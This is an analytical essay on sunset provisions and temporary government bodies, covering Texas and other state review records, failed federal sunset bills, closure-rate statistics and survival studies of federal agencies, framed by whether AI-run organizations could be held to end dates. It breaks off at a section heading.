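# Sunset provisions and temporary bodies: how often they end on time, and whether AI-run organizations could be held to deadlines

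## What is a sunset provision, and when has a body outlived its mandate?

A sunset provision, or sunset clause, is a rule that ends a law, power, programme or public body on a set date unless someone acts to renew it. A temporary body is a commission, office, agency or mission that its founders set up for a stated period or for a task with a natural end. Legislatures have used both for decades to keep government from accumulating organizations that nobody would create today. Founders could also write an end date into the charter of an AI-run organization, meaning a firm, office or other body in which AI agents make most operating decisions under whatever human authority remains. The record of human bodies is the obvious place to look for what happens when such a date arrives.

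### Who has to act

A public body with a sunset clause ends unless somebody renews it, while one without a clause continues until somebody ends it. The principal (the person or institution that gives an organization its mandate and may end it) has the same legal power in both cases. The Nevada Legislative Counsel Bureau's *Sunset Legislation* (1977), a briefing paper for state legislators, points out that every agency created by statute exists at the legislature's discretion, whether or not it has a sunset clause.

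A sunset clause shifts the burden of passing a bill from an agency's opponents to its supporters. Abolishing an agency normally takes a bill, which needs a sponsor, committee time, a majority in each chamber and a signature, and the agency's supporters can block it at any of these stages. Under a sunset clause, the agency ends unless its supporters pass a bill to keep it, which opponents can block in the same way.

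*Federal Sunset Proposals*, a history written for the Congressional Research Service (McMurtry, 2002), relates that when the US Senate had a federal sunset bill before it in 1978, the majority leader and majority whip feared for programmes whose renewal was blocked by a presidential veto or a filibuster (endless debate that keeps a bill from a vote). The bill's sponsor, Edmund Muskie, had to add a provision that let Congress fund such a programme for one year past its end date. A sunset clause removes protection from bodies that nobody wants, but it also gives new power to anyone who can block a bill, and a useful body can end because a legislature ran out of time.

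### Four arrangements under one name

People use the word "sunset" for several arrangements that work differently, so the closure rate for one is weak evidence of the rates for the others.

The simplest sunset provision is a clause that applies to a single body, such as the one Oklahoma put into a 1970s law reorganizing its Department of Transportation.

A general sunset review law puts a whole class of bodies on a timetable. Colorado's House Bill 1088, of 1976, gave the boards and commissions in the state's Department of Regulatory Agencies a life of six years, with a third of them coming due every other year from July 1977. According to the Nevada Legislative Counsel Bureau, a performance audit must be ready at least three months before an agency's end date. After a public hearing, legislators make a decision. They must weigh factors listed in the law, such as whether the agency let qualified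 applicants into the trade and whether the changes in law it recommended would help the public or the people it regulated. A sunset review is this process of evaluating a body on schedule before its end date and then choosing to continue, change or abolish it. McMurtry treats the review and the threat of termination as the two basic components of sunset measures, though many individual sunset clauses include the threat without a review.

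When an emergency power that needs periodic renewal expires, a permission ends, but the government that held the power and the office that exercised it remain. The relevant test is therefore whether anyone still uses the power, rather than whether a body closed.

Finally, a spending authorization can expire. The US Congress authorizes a programme in one law, often for a few years, and funds it through a separate annual law. When the authorization runs out, the law that founded the body usually remains in force, and Congress can keep funding it. Critics often cite the Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid. Its authorization expired in 1980, and it received $540 million for fiscal year 2026, according to *Congress Should Slay These Zombie Programs*, an article by the advocacy group Council for Citizens Against Government Waste.

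### What can happen on the date

An end date can turn out in four ways:

- The body closes, and its work stops with it.
- The body closes, and another body takes over its work (a transfer of functions).
- The competent authority renews the body, by moving the end date or removing it.
- The body lapses on paper but still operates: the date passes, nobody renews, and the work goes on as before.

"Lapse" means only that a date passed without renewal. Many bodies that lapse do then close, and those count as closures.

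It can be a little unclear when a body has ended, mostly because closing takes time. During a wind-down, a body settles its affairs but takes on no new work, so it seems fair to treat it as closed from the start of that period. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Agency Sunset Commission Act of 2025* (2025), a bill introduced in January 2025, would allow one year for this. It would also require the president to name another agency to keep the closed agency's records, stand in for it in unfinished lawsuits and carry out "any ongoing authority". A successor that exercises this authority has inherited at least some of the closed agency's functions, so the case should be counted as a transfer. Keeping the records alone would not be enough.

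### How to get a closure rate of 12.5 percent or 60 percent

Any count depends heavily on which of these outcomes one chooses. In a hypothetical case, a legislature creates ten boards in the same year, gives each six years, and schedules a review before each end date.

In the first round, one board closes and its work stops. Two close and hand their work to a larger department. One passes its date without a vote and keeps operating on money it still receives each year. The legislature renews the other six for another six years. In the second round, one of those six closes outright, one passes its date and keeps operating, and the legislature renews the other four again. That makes sixteen reviews after twelve years, ten in the first round and six in the second, since the board that kept operating past its first date never got a new date.

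| What counts as a closure | Boards | Share of the 10 boards | Share of the 16 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work stopped | 2 | 20% | 12.5% |
| The work stopped or moved to another body | 4 | 40% | 25% |
| The legal mandate ended, even if the board kept operating | 6 | 60% | 37.5% |

This law ended the mandates of 60 percent of the boards, but only one review in eight stopped anything, so its supporters and critics could each cite an accurate figure. The last row is the hardest to defend because two of its six "closures" are boards that still operate, but someone who searched only the statute book for expired mandates would reach that count in good faith.

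The share of bodies that have closed can only grow as a sunset law gets older, because a board that survives one review faces another. An old law will therefore seem more effective at closing bodies than a young one, even if its reviews are no more likely to end in closure. The hazard rate avoids this problem by measuring the chance that a body which has survived so far ends in the next period. Among the invented boards, it was three in ten for the first round, counting transfers as closures, and one in seven for the second, because seven boards were still operating when that round began.

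Published counts of abolished agencies also disagree. According to McMurtry, Texas counted 44 in 2001. *Reform Legislation Would Help Sunset Outdated Federal Programs*, a 2026 article from the National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group, gives 42 for the whole period since 1977. Abolished agencies don't usually come back, so someone has probably changed what counts as abolished.

### Renewal, neglect and evasion

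None of these rates shows whether a sunset clause did its job, because renewal can be a good result. If the principal reviewed the body before its date, could have let it end, and decided to keep it, the clause worked, because it forced a judgment that might otherwise never have happened. The deadline fails through neglect when the date passes, nobody with authority decides anything, and the body carries on. It also fails through evasion, for instance when a body shuts and its staff reopen under another name with the same work. Both are failures whatever the organization's merits, because no competent authority has chosen to keep it.

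A legislature that renews thirty boards in one bill on the last night of its session acts lawfully, but it may not have judged whether each board should continue. The boards also have a stake in that decision. The Nevada Legislative Counsel Bureau warned in 1977 that an agency reviewed too often would spend most of its time on public relations for the next review, while one reviewed too rarely would have time to entrench itself and gather interest groups that depended on it. The bureau also reported that some people thought fixed dates would only lead agencies to lobby for exemptions from the law. Such an exemption is lawful, but it removes the scheduled decision about whether the agency should continue.

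Strictly speaking, a body has outlived its mandate when its end date has passed, nobody has renewed it, and it still takes on new work. People often use the phrase more loosely, to mean that the problem has gone away or that the agency no longer does any good. They may well be right in a given case, but showing this requires an argument about the merits, which a count of missed deadlines can't provide.

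### From Douglas to Colorado

William O. Douglas, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission under Franklin D. Roosevelt and later became a Supreme Court justice, would probably have found this too forgiving. In his memoir *Go East, Young Man*, which the Nevada Legislative Counsel Bureau quotes, he argued that an agency does its creative work in its first decade or not at all, and afterwards is likely to become "a prisoner of bureaucracy" and of inertia. He told Roosevelt repeatedly that every agency he created should end within ten years, and that its charter should say so, since Roosevelt might not be around to dissolve it. Roosevelt, Douglas recalled, "would always roar with delight" and never did anything about it. The quoted passage doesn't mention renewal, so by Douglas's standard an agency still operating in its eleventh year has failed, however careful the review that extended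 it.

Bruce Adams, then with the public interest group Common Cause, wrote in 1976 that Douglas had feared the capture of regulators by the industries they regulate, and McMurtry repeats that version. Douglas himself blamed bureaucracy and inertia in his memoir. His own reason applies more widely, because inertia could afflict any organization, while capture is mainly a worry about regulators.

Adams's version suited the campaign of the 1970s. The Colorado chapter of Common Cause, frustrated with attempts to reform the state's regulatory boards, developed and popularized the modern scheme, in which a body ends automatically unless the legislature renews it after a review. Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, and 35 other states had followed by 1982. Congress had already tried the device on a small scale in a 1972 law that ended federal advisory committees after two years unless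 they were renewed or a statute set another term.

### The federal law that never came

Senator Joseph Biden introduced the first federal sunset bill in July 1975, but Muskie's bills drew most of the attention. According to McMurtry, the deadline moved later at almost every stage of their passage through the Senate. Muskie's 1976 bill put programmes on a four-year cycle, which the committee extended to five. His 1977 bill, S. 2, left its first committee with a six-year cycle and its second with a ten-year cycle. It also gained exemptions, including Social Security, Medicare, veterans' benefits and interest on the federal debt.

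The Senate passed S. 2 by 87 votes to 1 on October 11, 1978. That margin probably overstates support for the bill, because the vote came three days before the scheduled adjournment and the House had not yet acted, so senators could support the principle with little risk of the bill becoming law. The House referred the bill to two committees the next day and did nothing more. When Muskie's bill came back in the next Congress, the Senate Rules Committee replaced it in 1980 with a text under which no programme would end automatically, and that version never reached the floor.

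Later sponsors of federal sunset bills borrowed from Texas, where a standing commission reviews agencies on a twelve-year cycle. A 1998 House bill would have created a twelve-member federal commission, including eight members of Congress, to schedule an end date for each agency, which would take effect unless Congress acted to keep the agency. The Justice Department objected on constitutional grounds, arguing that the commission could abolish an agency created by statute even if Congress passed no new statute. The Supreme Court had held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can exercise legislative power only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president.

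Congress appears never to have enacted a general federal sunset law. McMurtry found none up to June 2002, and in 2026 the National Taxpayers Union was still campaigning for the first one. Representative Michael Cloud of Texas introduced the latest such bill, H.R. 489, the Federal Agency Sunset Commission Act, on January 16, 2025. A thirteen-member commission would give every agency an abolition date at least once every twelve years. The schedule would be set by a joint resolution, which both chambers must pass before it goes to the president, and this appears to answer the constitutional objection.

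Under H.R. 489, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, Congress could postpone an agency's sunset date by two years only with a supermajority in both chambers, but the bill doesn't require a supermajority to reauthorize the agency outright. The rule is presumably meant to push legislators to decide whether to keep an agency by the original date. A later Congress could still repeal the rule by ordinary law. WTFVote's *Federal Agency Sunset Commission Act of 2025* (2025), a bill-tracking page, shows no action on the bill after its referral to committee.

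A narrower bill has advanced further. H.R. 143, the Unauthorized Spending Accountability Act, would penalize and eventually end programmes whose spending authorizations have expired. In the first year after expiry, it would cut the total that Congress's appropriations committees may spend by 10 percent of the programme's funding, and in each of the next two years by 15 percent, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Business Meeting* (2025). The programme would then terminate. Congress could exempt a programme by reauthorizing it, but only if the new authorization included a three-year sunset clause. The committee approved the bill 25 to 19 on December 2, 2025, according to Plural Policy's *Unauthorized Spending Accountability Act* (2025). In 2026 its sponsor, Kat Cammack of Florida, tried to attach the text to another bill through the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to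 H.R. 8646, as Reported* (2026).

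## How often do state sunset reviews abolish agencies?

Congress never passed a general sunset law, so the record of sunset review comes from the states. Texas has one of the longest and best documented records. About 7 percent of its reviews since 1977 have abolished the agency outright, and about 9 percent more have led to a transfer or merger. National surveys suggest that between a tenth and a fifth of reviews ended a body, but most of those bodies were small, and some had stopped working before their review.

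### How a Texas review works

Each agency under the Texas Sunset Act has an end date in state law, and the legislature may extend its life by no more than 12 years at a time. A commission of five senators, five representatives and two members of the public reviews agencies as their dates approach. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), a public guide, sets out a process that takes nearly two years:

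1. About two years before its end date, the agency hands in an evaluation of its own performance.
2. The commission's staff check this evaluation, take confidential comments from anyone with an interest in the agency, and publish their own report with recommendations.
3. The commission holds a public hearing, where the agency responds and anyone may testify.
4. At a second meeting, the commission's members vote on what to recommend to the legislature.
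5. A bill to continue or change the agency goes through both chambers and then to the governor, like any other bill.
6. If no bill to continue the agency becomes law, the agency's mandate ends on its date, but it may operate for up to one more year to conclude its business.

During that last year the agency keeps its full powers unless the law provides otherwise, so it isn't limited to closing down its affairs. After that year, it must stop all activity. The laws it administered may still be in force, though, and the governor may name another agency to administer them, so an abolition can become an unplanned transfer.

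The Act lists fifteen criteria for reviewers, including whether the agency has achieved its goals and whether its work duplicates another agency's. The last criterion requires reviewers to assess how the agency uses AI systems in its own operations, how it oversees their use by the people under its jurisdiction, and how both affect its ability to do its job. A Texas agency that handed much of its work to AI agents would have to account for that at its next full review. But the criterion sets no limit on such use, and the commission would weigh it along with the other fourteen.

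### Forty-two abolitions in 603 reviews

The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews of agencies and programmes since 1977. Over that time the legislature abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright and "abolished and transferred or consolidated" another 54. The outright abolition rate is 7 percent of reviews, or 16 percent with the second group included. These rates are approximate because a single review can end more than one programme.

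Even these low rates add up, because an agency faces the risk again at every review. If the chance of outright abolition were 7 percent each time, an agency would have about a 75 percent chance of surviving four reviews (0.93 × 0.93 × 0.93 × 0.93). At 16 percent, the average agency would have roughly an even chance of remaining a separate body through all four. Four reviews on a 12-year cycle take 48 years, which is as long as the Texas law had existed in 2025. The risk varies greatly between agencies. A board that licenses a few hundred people is in much more danger than the prison system, which nobody expects the legislature to abolish.

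Some of the 603 reviews could never have ended in abolition. The Act subjects 16 river authorities, which manage water in particular river basins, to review but not to abolition. Agencies created by the state constitution are also protected from abolition. Four of the 13 entities that the commission evaluated for the 2025 legislative session were river authorities. Other reviews have a narrow scope, such as the 2025 review of the Real Estate Commission, which covered only the disclosures that property sellers must make. Excluding such reviews would raise the closure rate somewhat.

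The current count of 42 abolitions is also lower than the 44 that Texas counted in 2001. McMurtry records only 11 consolidations at that time, against 54 transfers and consolidations now, so someone has probably reclassified some of the older abolitions as transfers or consolidations, perhaps after noticing that the work had continued elsewhere. Outright abolitions made up four in five endings in the 2001 count but make up fewer than half in the current one. Anyone who used the older figures to show how much government Texas had eliminated probably overstated it.

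### The Texas Lottery Commission

The Texas Lottery Commission closed on September 1, 2025, but the lottery continued. The Sunset Advisory Commission had found that the agency often played a passive role in critical functions and had no clear vision for its future. Legislators introduced two bills to continue the agency but passed neither. Instead, they passed Senate Bill 3070, which moved the lottery and the regulation of charitable bingo to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation.

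The deadline worked as its designers intended in one respect, because the agency ended when its supporters didn't get the bill they needed. But the state still sells lottery tickets, so the case counts as a transfer. Senate Bill 3070 also set an end date for the lottery programme, September 1, 2029, with a limited review beforehand. That may matter more than the agency's closure, because legislators will have to decide about the lottery itself, and after four years instead of the usual twelve.

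Other Texas agencies have ended less drastically, through mergers. In 2019 the legislature merged the board for land surveyors with the one for engineers. It also put the four boards for psychologists, social workers, professional counselors, and marriage and family therapists under a new council that preserves each profession's own standards. Mergers like these can save on administration and clear backlogs of complaints, which were serious at the four boards, but the state still licenses the same professions.

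### From one in five to one in eight

Common Cause, which had promoted sunset laws, surveyed all 35 states that it counted as having one in 1981. According to the survey results in *The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens, 1982), the states had reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies since 1976. They had ended almost one in five, modified about one in three, and renewed the rest with little or no change.

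Daniels's *Termination, Innovation and the American States* takes a total of 271 terminations from this survey, but that figure may be an estimate rather than a count. The table it cites gives yearly percentages for only the 1,129 agencies whose outcomes the states had reported. Those percentages work out to about 204 terminations, or 18 percent. Applying 18 percent to all of the nearly 1,500 reviews gives about 271, so somebody may have assumed that the agencies with unknown outcomes were terminated at the same rate. That assumption isn't unreasonable, but it makes the figure less certain than a count would be.

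Two later figures suggest that closures became rarer. Daniels reports that the political scientist Richard Kearney counted more than 325 terminations up to January 1989. The National Conference of State Legislatures found that states had ended about 13 percent of the agencies they reviewed between 1976 and 1989. McNeely cites that finding in *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?*, an article for state legislators, and adds that the rate in Texas was about the same.

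If these numbers are comparable, the termination rate fell sharply. A rate of 13 percent and 325 terminations imply about 2,500 reviews. Subtracting the first 1,500 reviews and 271 terminations leaves 1,000 reviews and 54 terminations for the following seven years, a rate of about 5 percent. The actual drop may have been smaller, because the figures come from three different surveys and the 271 could be too high. Still, the Common Cause survey already shows a decline, with states ending 25 percent of the agencies they reviewed in 1977, 23 percent in 1978, and 16 to 18 percent in each of the next three years.

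### Were they mostly small boards?

One explanation for the decline is that the first reviews removed the easy cases. Stephens describes the terminated agencies as largely regulatory, which often meant occupational licensing boards. Common Cause had advised states to begin with such boards because they were small enough for legislators to learn on. Some had already stopped functioning. In 1980 Mississippi scheduled sixteen agencies for review and found that only one was still active, so abolishing the other fifteen would not have stopped any work. McNeely reports that the couple of dozen agencies Texas had abolished by the early 1990s were also mostly minor, and that many were abolished in the early years.

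More recent numbers support the point about size. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) collects results from eleven states, mostly for years between 2005 and 2014. Those states ended 104 of the 505 boards and laws they reviewed, or 21 percent. Ohio accounted for 79 of the 104, and it reviews far more small boards and ad hoc committees than other states do. The rate in the other ten states was about 11 percent, so the overall figure is not good evidence of a return to the rates of the 1970s. Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware ended nothing in 48 reviews.

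| Where and when | Reviews | Bodies ended | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 states, 1976–1981 | nearly 1,500 | about 271 | 18% |
| All states with reviews, 1976–1989 | about 2,500 (implied) | more than 325 | 13% |
| Eleven states, mostly 2005–2014 | 505 | 104 | 21% |
| The same states without Ohio | 231 | 25 | 11% |
| Texas since 1977, outright abolition only | 603 | 42 | 7% |
| Texas since 1977, with transfers and mergers | 603 | 96 | 16% |

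The evidence on early reviews is less clear. Texas ended 14 of the 79 bodies it reviewed between 2006 and 2013, or 18 percent, three decades after its law began. The 14 probably include mergers, in which case the rate is slightly above the state's long-run rate of 16 percent, and Texas doesn't seem to have run out of agencies to end. A well-staffed commission may keep finding agencies to merge, while states with weaker reviews may stop after the first round of closures, but eleven states are too few to establish this.

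A handful of states also account for much of the national total. By the time of Kearney's survey, Florida had ended 90 agencies and Illinois 50, together more than two-fifths of the 325. But Florida had also created 104 new agencies since 1978, according to Daniels. Sunset reviews don't prevent a legislature from creating agencies faster than the reviews abolish them.

### Why a third of the states had stopped by 1990

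States adopted sunset laws quickly, with more than twenty doing so by the end of 1977. Of the 36 states that eventually passed one, twelve had stopped using the process by 1990. Kearney, whom McMurtry quotes, attributed this to the money and time the process required, lobbying, disappointment at how few agencies closed, and low public participation, among other problems.

North Carolina repealed automatic termination in 1981, when the boards that oversee lawyers and doctors came up for review. Both professions disliked the recommendations of the state's sunset commission and lobbied legislators hard. The legislature removed the commission's staff and kept only a requirement that committees review certain boards. Stephens gives the lobbying a large part of the blame, though legislators also complained that the commission was expensive and slow. Colorado also faced a repeal bill that year,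 but its legislators rejected it by two to one and lengthened the review cycle from six years to ten.

The quality of the legislature also seems to have mattered. Kearney found that the states that gave up sunset review mostly had part-time legislators with little professional staff, who struggled to carry out serious reviews. Illinois was the exception. Daniels found that states usually slow to adopt new policies were among the first to adopt sunset laws. He suggests that states with professional legislatures felt less need for sunset laws because they could already oversee their agencies. If so, many of the states keenest on sunset review were also the least able to do it well.

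Disappointment at the number of closures can't fully explain why states quit sunset review, because some of those states had closed many agencies. Illinois had closed 50, Connecticut 29 and Arkansas 28.

Counting the sunset laws that remain is hard. McMurtry found at least 18 states with active sunset laws in 2002, at least 13 with repealed, suspended or inactive ones, and six that she could not firmly place in either group. Baugus and Bose's table for 2010 lists 33 states with at least one type of review law. That list includes Georgia and Indiana, which, according to McMurtry, had kept the evaluations but dropped automatic termination, so the higher count doesn't mean that states revived their sunset laws.

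Nevada has a similar arrangement. It was among the states that had repealed or suspended their sunset laws by 1990, and it brought back reviews in 2011. A legislative subcommittee must now examine each board at least once every ten years, according to the Council of State Governments' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*, which draws on a 2023 survey. The subcommittee only makes recommendations, and a parent body may reject them or ask for a bill to put to the full legislature. This is a useful audit, but those who want to close a board must still get a bill passed. McMurtry's count of 18 is the safer guide to how many states let agencies end by default, although it is more than twenty years old, and at least one state in her doubtful group, Florida, has since eliminated its sunset statute.

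### Costs, lobbying and savings

In the Common Cause survey, the median review cost $10,000 and took about 500 hours of staff time. Roughly one agency in five or six closed, so reviews cost about $55,000 per closure in the prices of the time. Half of the states complained that reviews took too long. Other states saved time by doing very little review. In 1977, for example, Alabama's House of Representatives voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours, or less than a minute each.

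The regulated professions had the strongest reason to take part. In 70 percent of the states, the average hearing drew 25 people or fewer, and a third of the officials who answered the survey heard only from licensed professionals. When asked why legislators voted against the reviewers' recommendations, 63 percent of officials named pressure from professional associations as a main reason. In Texas, the local Common Cause chapter compared campaign contributions with the outcomes of the 1979 reviews. The legislature had adopted the smallest shares of the commission's recommendations for the two professions that had given the most money, lawyers and real estate agents. Two cases don't prove much, and groups with more at stake would probably both give more and argue harder.

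By 1993 some of the most powerful people in Texas wanted to abolish sunset review. Governor Ann Richards was trying to clean up the state's insurance regulator, and found that lobbyists were using the agency's sunset review to undo her changes. She called sunset "the lobbyists' full-employment act." Part of the problem was that an agency can't continue without a bill, and lobbyists can attach their demands to that bill. McNeely relates that the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the House also thought the sunset commission had outlived its usefulness. A senator who had served on it twice introduced a bill to abolish it, but the commission survived.

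The Sunset Advisory Commission claims large savings against these costs, but the return it claims is far lower than in 2001. That year it put potential savings since 1982 at $719.9 million, or $42.50 for each dollar it had spent. A Nevada legislative study, which Baugus and Bose cite, gave $783.7 million for the 27 years up to 2009, or $27 per dollar. The commission now claims $1.1 billion since 1985, or $17 per dollar, up from $16 before the 2025 session. If the first two estimates are consistent with each other, reviews between 2001 and 2009 saved only about $64 million at a cost of about $12 million, which would still be a decent return of between $5 and $6 per dollar.

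The bigger problem is that the commission and its staff produce the Texas estimates themselves, often before any money has been saved. For the 2025 session, they expect net savings of about $135 million over five years. That entire figure depends on the prison system saving an estimated $147 million by getting inmates into and through rehabilitation programmes faster. Those savings may well happen and would be worthwhile, but they wouldn't come from abolishing an agency.

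Comparing state budgets is a more independent test. In a 2009 dissertation, which Baugus and Bose discuss, Jonathan Waller found that states with sunset laws spent slightly less than states without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. Baugus and Bose suggest that both results could be right, if inefficient states were more likely to adopt sunset laws and the reviews then brought them level with the others. That is possible, but Waller's result would also be expected if sunset laws had no effect on spending.

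Defenders of sunset review say that closures and savings are the wrong test. Stephens argued that the threat of termination exists to force a review, and that the goal is better government. Two-thirds of the states in the survey named greater efficiency and accountability as a main benefit, and a third reported that agencies had improved their procedures before a review began. These answers deserve less weight because most respondents were officials who ran the reviews, and Common Cause had campaigned for the laws.

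Changes in the law are stronger evidence that the Texas reviews have an effect. Legislators have adopted about 80 percent of the commission's recommendations since 2001. In the two sessions before 2025, they eliminated 68 types of licence, registration and permit, including those for guard dog trainers and cemetery brokers. More than 100,000 businesses and individuals had held them. These changes may not appear in a count of abolished agencies, but they affected what people in Texas may do without the state's permission. The high adoption rate could also mean that the commission has learned to recommend what legislators will accept. Even so, the reviews seem to have changed what agencies do more than how many there are.

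### Did sunset laws make states richer?

"An Iridescent Sunset," a 2025 paper by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics*, makes the far larger claim that adopting sunset provisions raised a state's real GDP per person by about 27 percent, or roughly $9,000, within ten years. Quandt gives these figures in a summary for the Archbridge Institute, a think tank. *New Research*, an article from the Cicero Institute, the think tank where Quandt works, puts the gain from sunset laws for agencies at 27 to 60 percent.

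The study uses state data from 1963 to 2022 and two standard methods. The first, difference-in-differences, compares the change in adopting states' economies with the change in other states' economies over the same years, and treats the gap as the effect of the law. The second, synthetic control, compares an adopting state with a weighted mix of other states that followed a similar economic path before the law passed. Both methods depend on the assumption that, without the law, the adopting state would have kept pace with its comparison group.

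The study's explanation is that early reviews move resources out of agencies of little value, which gives the economy a one-time boost rather than permanently faster growth. The study also looks at laws that put an end date on regulations instead of agencies. The clearest success is in Tennessee, where administrative rules since 1991 have expired within a year unless the legislature renews them. The estimated gain there is about $3,000 per person. Results in New Hampshire and Utah were positive but inconclusive.

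The 27 percent figure is very hard to believe. Spread over ten years, it amounts to about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth every year, from a process that mostly closed small boards, some of which were already dormant. The Texas commission itself claims budget savings of $1.1 billion over four decades, or around $35 for each current resident of the state. Removing a bad licensing rule can also help the economy without saving the government money, but those benefits would have to be enormous to explain the gap between $35 in total and $9,000 per person per year.

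More likely, something else happened in the adopting states at the same time. More than twenty of them passed their laws in 1976 and 1977, so the study has fewer independent cases than adopting states. The early adopters included Texas, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alaska, all major oil producers, and oil prices more than doubled soon afterwards. Alaska passed its sunset law in 1977, the year oil began to flow through the Trans-Alaska Pipeline. Unless the comparison states had a similar boom, a difference-in-differences estimate would include some of the oil money in the effect of sunset review.

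Quandt's caveats fit this explanation. In the Archbridge Institute summary, he reports that some groups of adopting states had smaller or negative effects, and that the average effect becomes "meaningfully smaller" when the study leaves out states without a good match. He infers that a subset of states drives the largest estimates. The Cicero Institute mentions none of these caveats in its article and calls the study the most rigorous test to date.

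Both authors' employers are relevant. Quandt is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, which campaigns for changes in state policy, and Jones works at Vulcan Technologies. Quandt's summary also recommends tougher sunset laws. None of this makes the estimate wrong, and to their credit, the authors published their data and code, so anyone can rerun the analysis without the oil states. Until somebody does, the study is weak evidence that sunset laws helped state economies at all, and very weak evidence that they helped by close to 27 percent.

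## Do agencies created with an end date die sooner?

Agencies created with an end date probably die sooner, though the evidence is thin. State sunset laws put whole classes of boards on a timetable, which leaves few similar boards without a date to compare them with. The comparison is easier at the federal level, where some agencies had a planned end and others did not. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that temporary federal agencies ended at nearly four times the yearly rate of others. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, found a smaller difference, which could be due to chance, among agencies of the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's 1930s programme of relief and reform. Together, the two studies cover only about 31 bodies with a planned end.

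### Why Kaufman found so few deaths

The best-known early count of how many agencies disappear is in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), where the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973. According to Boin and colleagues, he found that 15 percent of the 1923 agencies were gone by 1973. That is about 0.3 percent a year, and at that rate about half of the agencies would still exist after two centuries.

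Lewis gives a different figure for the same book, 27 terminations among 421 agencies, or 6 percent. Both figures are probably right. If those 27 were 15 percent of the 1923 agencies, there were about 180 agencies in 1923, and the other 240 or so must have been younger agencies that still existed in 1973. Kaufman could include the younger agencies only because they had survived. The 15 percent figure is better because it leaves them out, since they can't be used to measure the death rate.

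But even 15 percent is misleading because of survivor bias, the error of counting only agencies that lasted long enough to be seen. Kaufman's two snapshots, taken fifty years apart, miss every agency that began after the first and ended before the second. Boin and colleagues list 63 federal bodies created during Franklin Roosevelt's first term, and according to the dates they give, 43 had ended before the second snapshot in 1973.

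The agencies of 1923 had also survived their early years, when later research suggests agencies are most likely to be abolished. Kaufman looked only at agencies inside the executive departments, which may be less likely to be abolished than independent ones. He admitted that his selection favoured continuity, but people who cite him to show that agencies never die tend to leave that out.

### 251 terminations among 426 agencies

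Lewis avoided most of this bias by following agencies from their creation. He used the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory with an appendix of agencies terminated since 1933. Excluding advisory bodies and a few other types, he found 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which 251 had ended by the close of 1997.

The article gives this share as 62 percent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 percent, the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's short notice of the study. Boin and colleagues wrongly describe the 426 as agencies that existed in 1946. Most were founded later, some shortly before the count stopped, so the share that will eventually end is higher than 59 percent.

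A yearly rate is more informative. Lewis's data cover 6,550 agency-years (one agency existing for one year is one agency-year) and include 251 terminations, or 3.8 percent a year. This is about twelve times the rate implied by Kaufman's figure.

Part of the gap comes from what Lewis counted as a termination. He ignored simple name changes and agencies that moved intact into a larger one, but counted an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions all changed, even if its staff and some of its work carried on. After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, they eliminated the Bureau of Mines and most of its functions, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs. They also ended the National Biological Service, but most of its people and work went to the U.S. Geological Survey. Both were terminations by his rules, although the Bureau of Mines, which dated from the early twentieth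 century, was too old to be among the 426. The 59 percent therefore includes transfers of functions and greatly overstates how often work stopped.

Scholars can disagree about whether a particular agency ended. In 1949 the National Archives became part of the General Services Administration and got a new name and new duties over federal records. Lewis treats the result as a new agency, while Boin and colleagues treat it as the old one because it kept its leader, building and staff.

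### How a Cox model works

Simply comparing the share of temporary agencies that ended with the share of other agencies that ended could give a misleading picture of the effect of a planned end. An agency founded in 1995 had little time to end by 1997, and temporary agencies might have been more common in wartime, when all agencies faced a higher risk of ending.

Both studies therefore use a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard method in medical research. If one agency ended at age six, for example, the model compares its characteristics with those of every other agency that was still operating at that age. Repeating this for every termination gives an estimate of how much each characteristic raised or lowered the risk of termination. Agencies that still exist when the study ends are included in every comparison up to the age they have reached, so the researcher doesn't have to guess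 when they will end.

In symbols, the hazard rate of an agency at age *t* is:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline hazard that can rise or fall with age in any way. Each *x* is a characteristic of the agency, such as whether it is temporary (1) or not (0), and each *b* is its estimated coefficient. Increasing *x* by one multiplies the hazard by exp(b), called the hazard ratio, so a coefficient of zero means no effect.

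### Twenty temporary agencies

In the main model in Lewis, temporary agencies have about 3.7 times the hazard of ending that other agencies have (coefficient 1.30, standard error 0.33), with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.9 to 7.0. An agency with a 3.7 percent chance of ending each year, roughly the average for agencies that weren't temporary, would have a 69 percent chance of lasting ten years. With 3.7 times that risk, its chance would fall to 23 percent.

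The article doesn't state how many agencies were temporary, but it includes a second version of the model that leaves them out. This reduces the number of agencies from 423 to 403 and the number of terminations from 251 to 233, so the full model included 20 temporary agencies, 18 of which had ended. Their termination rate was about 10.5 percent a year, or 2.8 times the unadjusted rate for the other agencies.

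Eighteen of the twenty temporary agencies closed, which is a high rate, and the other two may not have been due to close yet. But these numbers don't show that the agencies closed on time, because Lewis recorded whether an agency was temporary but not when it was supposed to end. His model therefore can't distinguish an agency that closed five years late from one that was set up to last five years longer.

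A Cox model is also not well suited to studying deadlines. In its basic form, it assumes that a characteristic multiplies the risk of termination by the same factor at every age, but an effective end date should add little risk in the early years and a great deal when the date arrives. The ratio of 3.7 averages over both periods. Lewis tested the assumption and couldn't reject it, though with 20 temporary agencies on various timetables, the test probably had little chance of detecting a problem. A study designed around deadlines would measure each agency's age relative to its scheduled end.

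### Eleven New Deal bodies with a sunset clause

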